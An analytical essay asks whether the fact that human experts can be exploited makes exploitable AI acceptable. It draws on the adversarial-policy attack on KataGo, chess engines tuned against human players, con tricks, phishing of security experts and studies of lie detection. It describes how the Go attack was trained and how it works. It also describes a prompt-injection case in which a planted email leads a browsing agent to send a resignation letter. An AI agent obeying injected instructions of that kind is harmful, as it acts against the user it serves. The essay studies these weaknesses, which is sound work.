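# Human experts can be exploited too: does that make exploitable AI tolerable?

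## The argument from human exploitability and the results behind it

The human-exploitability argument is a common reply to reports that simple tricks can defeat very capable AI systems. People who make it argue that human experts fall for tricks too, and nobody concludes that they are frauds or unfit for their jobs, so the same weakness in an AI system is unremarkable, or at least tolerable. People have made this argument about game-playing programs, and a similar one about AI agents that read email and browse the web for their users. An *exploit* is a repeatable input, line of play or approach that makes an agent act against its own goal, or against the goal of whoever it works for. The word covers a sequence of moves in a board game, a phishing email and a confidence trick, which is partly why people so easily compare AI systems with human experts.

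Much of the debate goes back to a result in the board game Go.

### The attack on KataGo

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one, and Go programs have grown stronger since. By 2022 the strongest publicly available one was KataGo, developed by David Wu. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is usually measured in "visits" per move, and more visits make the program stronger.

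In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an *adversarial policy* against KataGo. An adversarial policy is a program trained solely to beat one particular opponent by provoking its mistakes, rather than by playing well in general. This one played by the normal rules of Go, and its advantage came from training, where it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and, while searching ahead, could query that copy's network for the moves KataGo was likely to make. The team started it from random weights against early, weak versions of KataGo and raised the difficulty whenever it began to win reliably.

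With 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary first learned to make a version without search pass too early, which ends the game and loses it under computer scoring rules. Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, since it fails under the rules people use. The team blocked it with a hand-written rule and continued training, and the next adversary exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play on the board. Its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Using 600 visits per move, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is well above the best human players. More search helped, but far from enough to protect KataGo. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

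The adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website. Other novices also beat it when the team put it on a public Go server for a month.

Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a strong amateur, then learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. The trap also worked in the fifteenth game, but the program had enough points left to win anyway. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a top human player beat practically anyone. The method worked on Leela Zero, a different Go program, and other players have since used it against several more.

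### The circular-group blunder

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points that touch a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

The attacker begins with a small group inside an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then loosely encircles the ring from outside and starts to fill its liberties. A reasonably good human player would notice and defend in time, but KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

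*Adversarial policies in Go* includes a commentary on one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90 percent by move 9. The encirclement starts at move 74 and takes more than a hundred moves to complete. As late as move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In some similar positions, KataGo missed the right move even with a billion visits of search.

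Wu offered an explanation in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023. In KataGo's type of network, each point on the board passes information only to its neighbours, layer by layer. A natural way to count liberties in such a network is to pass a running total along the stones of a group. This works if the group branches like a tree, but if it closes into a ring, the total can go round repeatedly, counting the same liberties two or three times and making the group look far safer than it is. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that something like this was happening. Large vulnerable rings probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) broke three later defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found the same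 weakness in a program with a different type of network, so Wu's explanation cannot be complete.

### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Average-case performance is how well a system does in the situations it ordinarily meets, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs that suit it least. KataGo is superb on average but dreadful in the worst case, a combination called *brittleness*. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) says that a system can surpass top professionals in the common case and still do worse than an amateur in certain situations. A counting method that fails in one game in a thousand barely affects average results, but an opponent who can trigger that failure at will can win nearly every game.

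*Exploitability* measures how much more an opponent can gain by targeting an agent's particular weaknesses than it could gain against a flawless agent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy's exploitability is the opponent's average score when it plays the best possible counter-strategy, minus its average score when both sides play optimally.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates exploitability. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. A flawless player throws each shape a third of the time at random, and no opponent can average more than 0 against that. Suppose another player throws rock 50 percent of the time and paper and scissors 25 percent each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always throwing rock would average 0, and always throwing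 scissors would average −0.25. Paper is therefore the best reply, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. Yet this player breaks even on average against an opponent who throws at random, just as the flawless player does, so even a long record of scores from such games would not reveal the flaw.

Go is too large for anyone to compute the best reply to a player's strategy, so a successful adversary gives only a lower bound on how exploitable that player is. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often, so that flawless play averages zero. An adversary that wins 97.3 percent of its games then averages about 0.95 points a game, out of a possible 1.

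Human champions do no better on this measure. ELF OpenGo, a program weaker than KataGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 by playing ordinary good Go. Any opponent's winnings set a lower bound on exploitability, so the best humans are also close to the maximum. To that extent, the human-exploitability argument is correct. KataGo is strange, however, because it beats the professionals but loses to an adversary that a novice can beat. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of loop as a sign that they had found a specific weakness rather than just built a stronger player. A fair comparison between people and machines therefore has to include how weak a player can carry out the exploit, and also the *attack budget*, meaning the attempts, computation, information and money that an attacker may use to look for one.

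### The argument and the people who make it

Newspapers reported Pelrine's win in February 2023, and it prompted a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, titled *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*. The opening post described the result as some evidence that deep learning lacks something important for general intelligence. Its writer had expected adversarial policies to exist but was surprised that a person could learn one without colossal effort. The writer conceded that some bizarre strategy might also defeat a Go professional, but found it hard to believe that another human could easily learn it.

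Several replies said that humans are exploitable too. One commenter pointed to con artists, social engineers, shoplifters and cult recruiters, who know many ways to steer people into predictable mistakes. Another mentioned optical illusions and stage magic. A third cited preparation for chess world championships, where players look for lines that lead a human opponent into trouble even though they are not the best in theory. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, someone compared the attack on KataGo to studying Magnus Carlsen's games with a computer and then playing whatever refutation it found.

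Others thought the similarity was superficial. One objected that no stage magician can win at Go by playing a weird sequence of legal moves. A commenter of roughly 3-dan amateur strength added that no human player beyond the beginner stage would make KataGo's mistake. This objection seems fair for most of the examples, since the victim of a con artist is seldom losing at the thing they are expert in. Chess preparation is the exception and the closest parallel anyone in the thread offered.

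The finding may also have been less obvious beforehand than it later seemed. In the LessWrong comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers behind the attack recalled the advice they got at the start of the project. About half the people who commented on the chances of finding such a vulnerability thought it extremely unlikely, and about half said that such vulnerabilities obviously existed. People on both sides were usually very confident. This is a recollection, not a survey, but it suggests that some of those who later found the result unsurprising were judging it in hindsight.

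Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Some AI systems with excellent average performance have exploits.
2. Human experts have exploits too.
3. People do not treat an expert's exploits as proof that the expert lacks skill, and they go on trusting experts with serious work.
4. The exploits of AI systems resemble those of human experts in every respect that matters for premise 3.
5. Therefore the exploits of AI systems do not prove a lack of skill, and they are no bar to trusting those systems with serious work.

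The Go result establishes premise 1, and hardly anyone would deny premise 2 in its general form. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. The conclusion also combines claims that need different evidence, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Three versions of the argument

The diagnostic version of the argument is only that exploits do not show that a system lacks real skill. KataGo beats every professional, so it is skilled by any ordinary standard, but it is less clear whether it has the concepts a human player has. Liberties are among the most basic ideas in Go, and KataGo had apparently learned a substitute that works in almost every game. Comparing the kinds of mistakes that people and AI systems make can help show whether such a system lacks human concepts. If human experts have blind spots in their own field that a much weaker player can learn to exploit repeatedly, then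 KataGo's failure looks like something that happens to skilled agents generally. If people reliably recognize the traps that catch AI systems, the failure looks more like a gap in understanding.

According to the normative version of the argument, a system that is no worse than a human is good enough. Testing this requires measuring how often attacks succeed against the system and against humans when attackers have the same resources, and how much damage a successful attack does. It also requires deciding what "no worse" means, and in Go the answer depends on the definition. By win rate against the strongest available opponent, KataGo at high search settings is harder to beat than any person. But it clearly fails the standard that Tseng and colleagues call "human robust", which requires that nobody can make the agent commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.

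The practical version of the argument recommends managing AI systems the way organisations manage fallible staff, and makes no claim about what is acceptable in principle. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) comes close to this position. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send email for its user. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, so that it does something the user did not ask for. In OpenAI's demonstration, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the planted email and sends the chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

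OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and judged it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Its stated goal was an agent that users could trust like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, read its confirmation requests carefully, and give it narrow tasks, as they might with a new human assistant. OpenAI called prompt injection an open challenge that would take years of work, and did not argue that its similarity to scams on people makes it tolerable. The practical version of the argument would be stronger with evidence that controls designed for people also cut losses when the worker is an AI system, without making the system useless.

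Someone can accept one version and reject another. For example, they can regard KataGo as a brilliant Go player and still refuse to bet on it against Pelrine.

Five replies to the argument all attack premise 4:

- **Search.** An attacker can run a copy of an AI system millions of times and keep whatever works, whereas a human target allows few attempts and may remember them.
- **Scale.** A trick that works on one expert yields what that expert controls, while an exploit for a widely used AI system may work wherever the system runs.
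- **Speed.** An AI agent can carry out a long series of harmful actions before any person has looked at the first.
- **Correlation.** Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a second copy is a poor check on the first, while two people are more likely to make different mistakes.
- **Institutions.** Audits, second signatures, appeals and liability surround human experts, and what people have learned to tolerate is the expert together with those checks.

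## Exploiting experts in chess: anti-computer play and engines tuned against humans

Chess has decades of matches between grandmasters and machines, but part of that record is evidence of people exploiting engines, using a set of methods called "anti-computer chess". The evidence of engines exploiting people is more recent, and most of it comes from games in which the engine starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen.

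### When grandmasters exploited engines

Engines of the 1990s and early 2000s searched possible moves and replies to a limited depth, then scored the resulting positions with a formula based on things like material, pawn structure and king safety. If an engine looks ten half-moves ahead and its opponent starts a manoeuvre that takes sixteen to succeed, no position within its search scores badly because of the threat. The engine therefore does nothing about it, and by the time the search reaches it there may be no defence left. Players therefore looked for slow plans, preferably in closed positions, where locked pawns leave little for an engine to calculate.

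In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played eight games against the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He won the second and third by playing conservatively for long-term advantages that the program's search did not reach. The match rules helped him by requiring the programmers to freeze the code beforehand and giving him a copy to practise against for several months. Researchers later had similar access to KataGo. The match still ended 4–4. Kramnik lost the fifth game through a blunder and the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which was risky against engines that defended very accurately. The blunder shows that champions make mistakes, but it was not an exploit, because nobody could have deliberately reproduced it.

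Anti-computer play was never as reliable as its reputation suggests. Garry Kasparov tried unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 so that the machine couldn't rely on its library of stored moves. The plan backfired, and he said afterwards that it had forced him to play against his own style too. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper about making chess programs more creative, notes that successful examples of anti-computer tactics became rarer as the machines improved. Deeper search let them calculate further ahead. Almost all modern engines also score positions with a neural network, which can learn that a certain structure tends to lose in the long run without calculating the moves that lead to the loss.

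Chess engines still have some blind spots. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, evaluated its position as an almost certain win. Its opponent had a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break into, which the columnist says humans can readily see. The game was drawn after 132 moves. KataGo has the same kind of blind spot, but Stockfish lost half a point to it and still won the match.

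### Preparing for one opponent

Opening preparation is the nearest thing in ordinary chess to an exploit aimed at a particular person. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes a recent example from the sixth game of the 2026 world championship match. Javokhir Sindarov chose the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, a risky opening, to surprise Gukesh D. On move 13 he sacrificed the exchange, giving up a rook for a less valuable piece. The position became extremely sharp, with Gukesh's king under pressure and his time running short. Gukesh blundered on move 23 and lost two moves later.

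This resembles the attack on KataGo in that Sindarov accepted some objective risk for its effect on his opponent. But he is one of the best players in the world, and the opening only gave him a position in which Gukesh was more likely to go wrong. He still had to play it well. The opening also loses its surprise once the game is published.

Preparation could become more like the Go attack if software could predict what a particular opponent will do. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested such predictions on about 1.56 million moves by players rated above 2500 on the chess site Lichess. A model that knew the players' ratings but not their identities correctly predicted 62.0 percent of the moves. Adding engine analysis and a learned description of each player's style raised this to only 62.8 percent. Style alone reduced the prediction error by about 0.4 percent.

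The result suggests that most of what is predictable about strong players is shared by players of similar strength. An attacker may therefore not need data on Nakamura or Gukesh if a general model of strong humans is good enough. But predicting moves is different from provoking mistakes, and a small edge in one player's favourite opening could still decide a game.

### How the odds engines work

In *odds chess*, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. A strong engine that starts without a knight is objectively losing whatever it plays, and the moves it normally rates highly often lead to a simple, hopeless endgame. To win, it needs moves that a fallible opponent will answer badly.

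Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source engine that uses a neural network and a search similar to KataGo's. Volunteers have turned it into a family of odds-playing bots on Lichess in three steps. Each step made the program account more for its opponent's fallibility.

Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and a setting called contempt adjusts those estimates for a difference in strength between the players. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggests settings for knight odds, where Leela starts without a knight, that amount to a 2700-rated player facing someone 250 points weaker. Matthew Sadler, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, describes this as telling Leela how much weaker the opponent is and asking for the best winning chances. Leela then scores a messy position above an exchange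 of pieces that leads to a simple loss, even if the messy position is objectively worse. Sadler observes that in odds games keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to sacrifice a pawn or two on top of the missing piece.

**Fine-tuning.** Contempt changes how Leela scores positions but does not change the part of the network that proposes moves, so the next step was to retrain the network. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains the method in a December 2025 forum thread with Larry Kaufman, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In the training games, Leela plays a piece down against a network that imitates human play, and the two never swap colours. The retrained network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so its search can look for moves that humans are likely to miss. Kaufman, a grandmaster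 who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, says the training uses between 100,000 and about 500,000 games. That is a small number for the field, because the training starts from a network that already plays superbly.

**Search-contempt.** The last step changes the search, and it takes a little more explaining. Leela explores possible continuations one visit at a time. At each position on the way it follows the move with the highest value of

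Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's initial probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those visits that went to this move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have had little attention. As visits accumulate, Q takes over and most visits go to whatever has turned out well.

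The ordinary search also applies this rule on the opponent's turns, so the simulated opponent plays better the longer the search runs. An engine needs this against another engine, but it is a mistake against a person, because the search drops each trap once it finds the refutation, even if no human would have found it in time.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, proposed a simple remedy. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the usual rule up to a set number of visits, then keeps choosing moves in the proportions reached by that point. Suppose the limit is ten visits, of which seven went to a natural-looking capture and three to a quiet defensive move. From then on, the simulated opponent captures 70 percent of the time, even if further search shows that capturing loses. On Leela's own turns the search follows the usual rule throughout, so Leela benefits fully from calculating further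 while its simulated opponent stays as weak as it was after ten visits.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, Leela's results improve up to 800 positions and then get worse, because its play starts to resemble that of a normal top engine, whereas its results with search-contempt keep improving. At 20,000 positions, search-contempt wins more than three times as often as ordinary search against the same opponent. Both versions do the same amount of search, so the difference comes from the assumption about the opponent's mistakes. This makes the comparison about as clean a measurement as anyone has of what exploitation adds to plain strength. Against people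 online, the change gained the bots about 150 rating points, enough to turn an even match into a 70 percent score.

The method closely resembles the search used in the attack on KataGo, and Mcgowan mentioned borrowing that search as a way to improve the bots further. The Leela developers had a harder job in one respect, because the Go researchers could query KataGo's actual network, while Leela has only an imitation of how people in general play.

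### What the bots have done to strong players

Before these changes, a grandmaster with an extra knight could expect to beat an engine if the game wasn't too fast. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best earlier result was the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. The fine-tuned Leela then played an unofficial 18-game match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2.

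At blitz speed, the results became lopsided even against the world's elite. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played Leela 16 times at knight odds, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. He won the first game and drew two, but lost the match 14–2. This was a comparatively good result, since other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura then played with an extra rook, but the bigger handicap helped less than he expected and he lost 9.5–4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

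The programmer Christopher Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, complained that it is far too easy to make dumb errors in blitz and that the results prove nothing. He asked for games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman agreed that errors are more frequent and larger in blitz, but said that strong players are hard to recruit for longer games and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

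Some longer games partly support Whittington. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight knight-odds games against Leela, with an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Benjamin won the match with 2 wins, 5 draws and 1 loss (Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). The bots began to use search-contempt a month later.

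Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the best test with the newer search, held on November 29, 2025. The human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and played for prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

The Elo rating system can convert this result into a performance rating. When two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Leela scored 18 + 4 = 22 points out of 31, or 71 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or about 155 points. The human players' ratings averaged 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321, just above the 2300 needed for the title of FIDE Master. The figure may be too low, because 12 of the 17 players at these odds were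 between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

Leela performs much better against humans in faster games. In rook-odds blitz against identified grandmasters from the top 50, with an average rating of 2714, it had 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. By the same calculation, that is a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its performance in Jerusalem. Overall, the Leela team estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with an opponent rated about 2400 who has an extra rook, or one rated about 2600 who has an extra knight.

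The latest public results are from March 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. Players contested more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move, and only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, winning by 20 points to 14. Xiong had a losing record on the first day and credited his win to earlier practice against the queen-odds bot. Several other grandmasters tried and scored far below even.

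### How people lose to Leela

A flawless player with an extra rook would almost certainly win every game, so every half point Leela scores is a sign of exploitability in the broad sense. But any very strong opponent would score some of those points. People who follow the bots disagree about how much of their success depends on specifically human weaknesses. M. Ansari, a forum regular, thought the bots' preference for tricky moves over strong ones works very well against humans and probably less well against other engines. Kaufman replied that the side with less material is right to avoid even exchanges against any opponent. He said that the odds bots do far better than normal engines in tests against programs trained on human games, and that their advantage is probably smaller, though still clear, against traditional engines. If he is right, Leela exploits weaker players in general as well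 as some specifically human habits.

The article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples of both. Leela will retreat a knight to a worse square to avoid exchanging it, which an equally strong opponent would probably punish. It also chooses odd pawn structures that people have little experience with.

The human then tends to lose gradually. In Jerusalem, Leela typically reduced its disadvantage bit by bit until its opponent made one serious error that made the game close, and then won through the opponent's further small errors. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent on Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with an engine's, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. In most of the decisive mistakes, the player missed a deep tactical complication that a master can usually spot given enough time. Obvious blunders matter more at queen odds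 and in fast games.

People can usually tell what Leela is doing, and this helps them somewhat. Ansari, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, recommends making almost any concession to exchange pieces, and even giving back the queen if the simpler position is still winning. Players in the 2026 challenge could draw fairly easily, since Leela generally allowed a repetition of moves when it was still far behind. Pablo Restrepo, a self-described street fighter, revived something like anti-computer chess in 2025. With an extra rook, he locked the pawns and shuffled his king back and forth while Leela failed to find a way in. This got him five draws and no wins in 14 blitz games.

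### Is this the same as the Go exploit?

The odds results answer the objection that people who trick experts seldom beat them at their own specialty. Leela beats grandmasters at chess, using legal moves, from positions the grandmasters ought to win, because its developers optimized it against human mistakes. They did not need to train it on Nakamura for it to beat him. What it learned from imitations of human players also worked against real players it had not trained against, so the weaknesses must be fairly common among strong players. Someone who argues that exploitable flaws are normal in skilled agents can reasonably call this the best evidence available.

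These exploits differ greatly, however, from the circular-group attack on KataGo, which is one fixed plan that an amateur can learn. Leela's traps vary from game to game, and they work because Leela can calculate better than any human once the position becomes complicated. None of the results involves a weak player beating grandmasters by copying Leela's openings. They therefore show that an opponent with superhuman skill can exploit human experts, whereas KataGo can lose to people it would easily beat in an ordinary game.

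Extra thinking time also helps Leela's human opponents much more than extra search helps KataGo. Going from blitz to a slow game is worth hundreds of rating points to them, enough to make a one-sided match competitive. KataGo still lost most of its games to the adversary even with vastly more search. It misses a threat that a reasonably good human player would notice, whereas the tactics Leela's opponents miss are hard to see.

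These differences favour the critics on the diagnostic version of the argument, which is about whether exploits reveal a lack of real skill. Losing to deep tactics under pressure is what we would expect of players with limited calculating ability, and it gives no reason to think that grandmasters misunderstand how the pieces work. KataGo's failure does give reason to doubt its understanding of liberties. The odds games give defenders of AI systems more support on the normative version. Anyone who proposes "no worse than a human expert" as a standard has to say who is attacking, because the human standard is not very high against an opponent like Leela.

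Defenders can also reply that a simple trick that reliably beats grandmasters might exist undiscovered, because nobody has been able to search a grandmaster for weaknesses the way Wang and colleagues searched KataGo. The developers of the odds bots worked with imitations, and even good imitations predict only about six in ten of a strong player's moves. But people have been trying to beat each other at chess for centuries, with a great deal at stake, and a trick that an amateur could use against the world's best would probably have turned up by now.

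## Confidence tricks and blind spots in human experts

Outside games, many people with no great skill in an expert's field have outwitted the expert. The cases most relevant to the human-exploitability argument are those in which the victim was an expert in the very thing the attacker exploited. The well-known cases vary a lot in how closely they fit this description.

### How a long con works

A long con is a fraud carried out over many encounters, or at least over a long conversation. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the defenses a con artist has to overcome. People judge a request by what they can see and hear, by who is asking, and by what is normal for the situation. They also tend to stop and think when something feels off. All of these defenses work against a stranger who simply asks a cashier for the money in the till.

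A con artist starts by building trust. In the online frauds known as "pig butchering", scammers get to know a victim over a long series of friendly exchanges before they go after any money, so the request seems to come from a friend.

The con artist also supplies a false context. In the "big store" cons of the Depression era, teams of swindlers set up fake businesses and filled them with accomplices, so a victim who looked for signs of fraud saw a working office. Good judgment offers little protection here, because the victim can reason sensibly from the evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

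The con artist then applies pressure, such as a deadline, a threat or an order from someone in authority, to give the victim a reason to act before checking with an outsider. Small early concessions also help the con artist, because refusing the next request would mean admitting that those concessions were a mistake.

Between 1994 and 2004, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer, and persuaded managers in a single call to strip-search employees. He succeeded at more than thirty McDonald's restaurants alone, according to the Kentucky court opinion that Turley (2009) quotes in *Kentucky Court Reduces But Upholds Punitive Award Against McDonald's*. Courthouse News describes a 2004 call in which an assistant manager had a young employee strip-searched on suspicion of stealing a purse or wallet. Over the next three hours, several other people came to the office to sit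 with the employee, and one sexually assaulted her on the caller's orders.

McDonald's already knew about the hoax. In a statement published by ABC News as *McDonald's Response*, the company said that it had used its training manual to forbid managers to search anyone and to tell them to phone the local police if a caller asked for a search. The warning was available in every US restaurant, but the trick still worked. The managers were not experts in police procedure, so this is weak evidence about experts. But it is a clear case of one attacker successfully using much the same script on many people.

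### Phishing people who know about phishing

The best-fitting case is that of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked. He also talks about scams on the radio most weeks. In March 2025 he was in London, badly jet-lagged, and had spent part of the previous day with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discussing how to promote login methods that resist phishing.

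That morning, as Hunt recounts in *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, he read an email that seemed to come from Mailchimp, the company that sends his newsletter. It led him to believe he couldn't send the newsletter until he dealt with a problem. He followed the link, entered his password and a one-time code, and the page hung. He realized what had happened within moments and changed his password, but the attacker's software had already exported his mailing list of about 16,000 records.

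The attacker did not have to build trust, because Hunt already trusted Mailchimp. Hunt's password manager, which fills in passwords on sites it recognizes, left the fields empty. He ignored this warning because many legitimate services have people register at one address and log in at another. His phone's email app hid the sender's address, and by the time he saw it on a computer he had already decided to log in. He was also used to entering his password on every visit, because Mailchimp's login sessions were short.

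Hunt had recognized many similar emails before, and he put much of the blame on tiredness. He saw no reason to think the attacker had singled him out, and another website's operator had received the same email. If he was right, a mass mailing happened to reach him on a morning when he was tired, and the attacker had not found a weakness peculiar to him.

Six months later, a similar email fooled Josh Junon, who maintained several of the most heavily used packages on npm, a registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code. According to The Hacker News (2025), the sender posed as npm support and asked him to update his two-factor authentication by September 10. The linked page captured his username, password and one-time code. The attacker then published malicious versions of 20 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week.

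Junon's explanation was much like Hunt's. In a post reproduced in Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*, he wrote that the email had looked "very legitimate" and that he'd had a stressful week. Fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* reports that someone else noticed the compromised packages and told him roughly an hour after they began to appear. Junon's expertise is in software rather than fraud, so his case fits slightly less well than Hunt's, but he surely knew more about logins and web addresses than most people who receive such emails.

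### Project Alpha

In 1979 Washington University in St. Louis opened a laboratory to study psychic phenomena, with $500,000 from the aircraft manufacturer James S. McDonnell. The magician James Randi doubted that its staff could detect cheating. Two young magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, went to the laboratory posing as psychics and used tricks to make it look as if they could bend metal with their minds.

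Accounts differ on how well this worked. According to the *Skeptic's Dictionary* entry *Project Alpha*, the magicians were 18 and 17 at the start and fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments. The laboratory's side is in *The Project Alpha Papers* (2015), an archive assembled by its former director, the physicist Peter Phillips. He agrees that the magicians deceived the staff at first, often with simple misdirection, and that the laboratory reported apparent psychic effects at a conference in August 1981. But by then the staff had discussed the results with Randi and added words like "apparently" to their paper. They tightened their controls on his advice, saw no more effects and stopped working with the pair in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983.

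Even if Phillips is right about the dates, the first phase is a good example of exploitation. The laboratory's whole purpose was to test claims of psychic powers, and two teenagers with no scientific training got past its tests. The researchers knew how to run experiments on honest subjects, but they lacked a conjuror's skill at anticipating what an observer will fail to check. Phillips's account also suggests that the remedy was fairly easy. He says the staff took precautions once Randi had raised a real possibility of trickery, without needing proof that these two were cheating.

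### Can professionals spot a liar?

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo tested whether people whose job is to detect deception do better. Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covered 206 documents and 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, participants saw recordings, about 50 seconds each, of 16 strangers, and usually half the statements were lies.

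On average people correctly judged whether a statement was true or a lie 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They believed 61 percent of the true statements and more than 52 percent of the lies, so lying made a speaker only slightly less likely to be believed.

The judges included 2,842 people whose jobs are supposed to make them good at detecting lies. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports that such professionals do no better than anyone else, and that individuals barely differ in this ability.

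Other results from Bond and DePaulo help explain why long cons work. People were worse at telling lies from truths when the speaker had had time to prepare. Seeing a speaker beforehand improved accuracy a little, from 52 to 56 percent in direct comparisons, but across all the studies people were more inclined to believe a speaker they had seen before. A con artist who becomes familiar to the victim benefits from this inclination, as well as from careful preparation.

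These experiments exclude most of what fraud investigators do. The judges had no special aids, and only about one group in eight had a special incentive to answer correctly. A detective who can check bank records is in a much stronger position. The results are a good reason not to rely on an expert's unaided ability to spot liars, but they are weak evidence of how often a proper investigation fails.

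### Looking straight at a gorilla

Experts can also miss things when nobody is lying to them. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between basketball players in white shirts. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

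Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tried a similar test on 24 radiologists, who searched five sets of CT images for small growths in the lungs called nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it, and they were much worse at finding the nodules. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and others like it.

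Radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas, but they also miss abnormalities that matter medically. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass, and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Years of experience made no apparent difference.

Experience seemed to help in a simulated traffic stop, where about 58 percent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33 percent of experienced officers. Hults and colleagues describe the overall evidence on expertise as mixed, and many of the studies were too small to settle the question.

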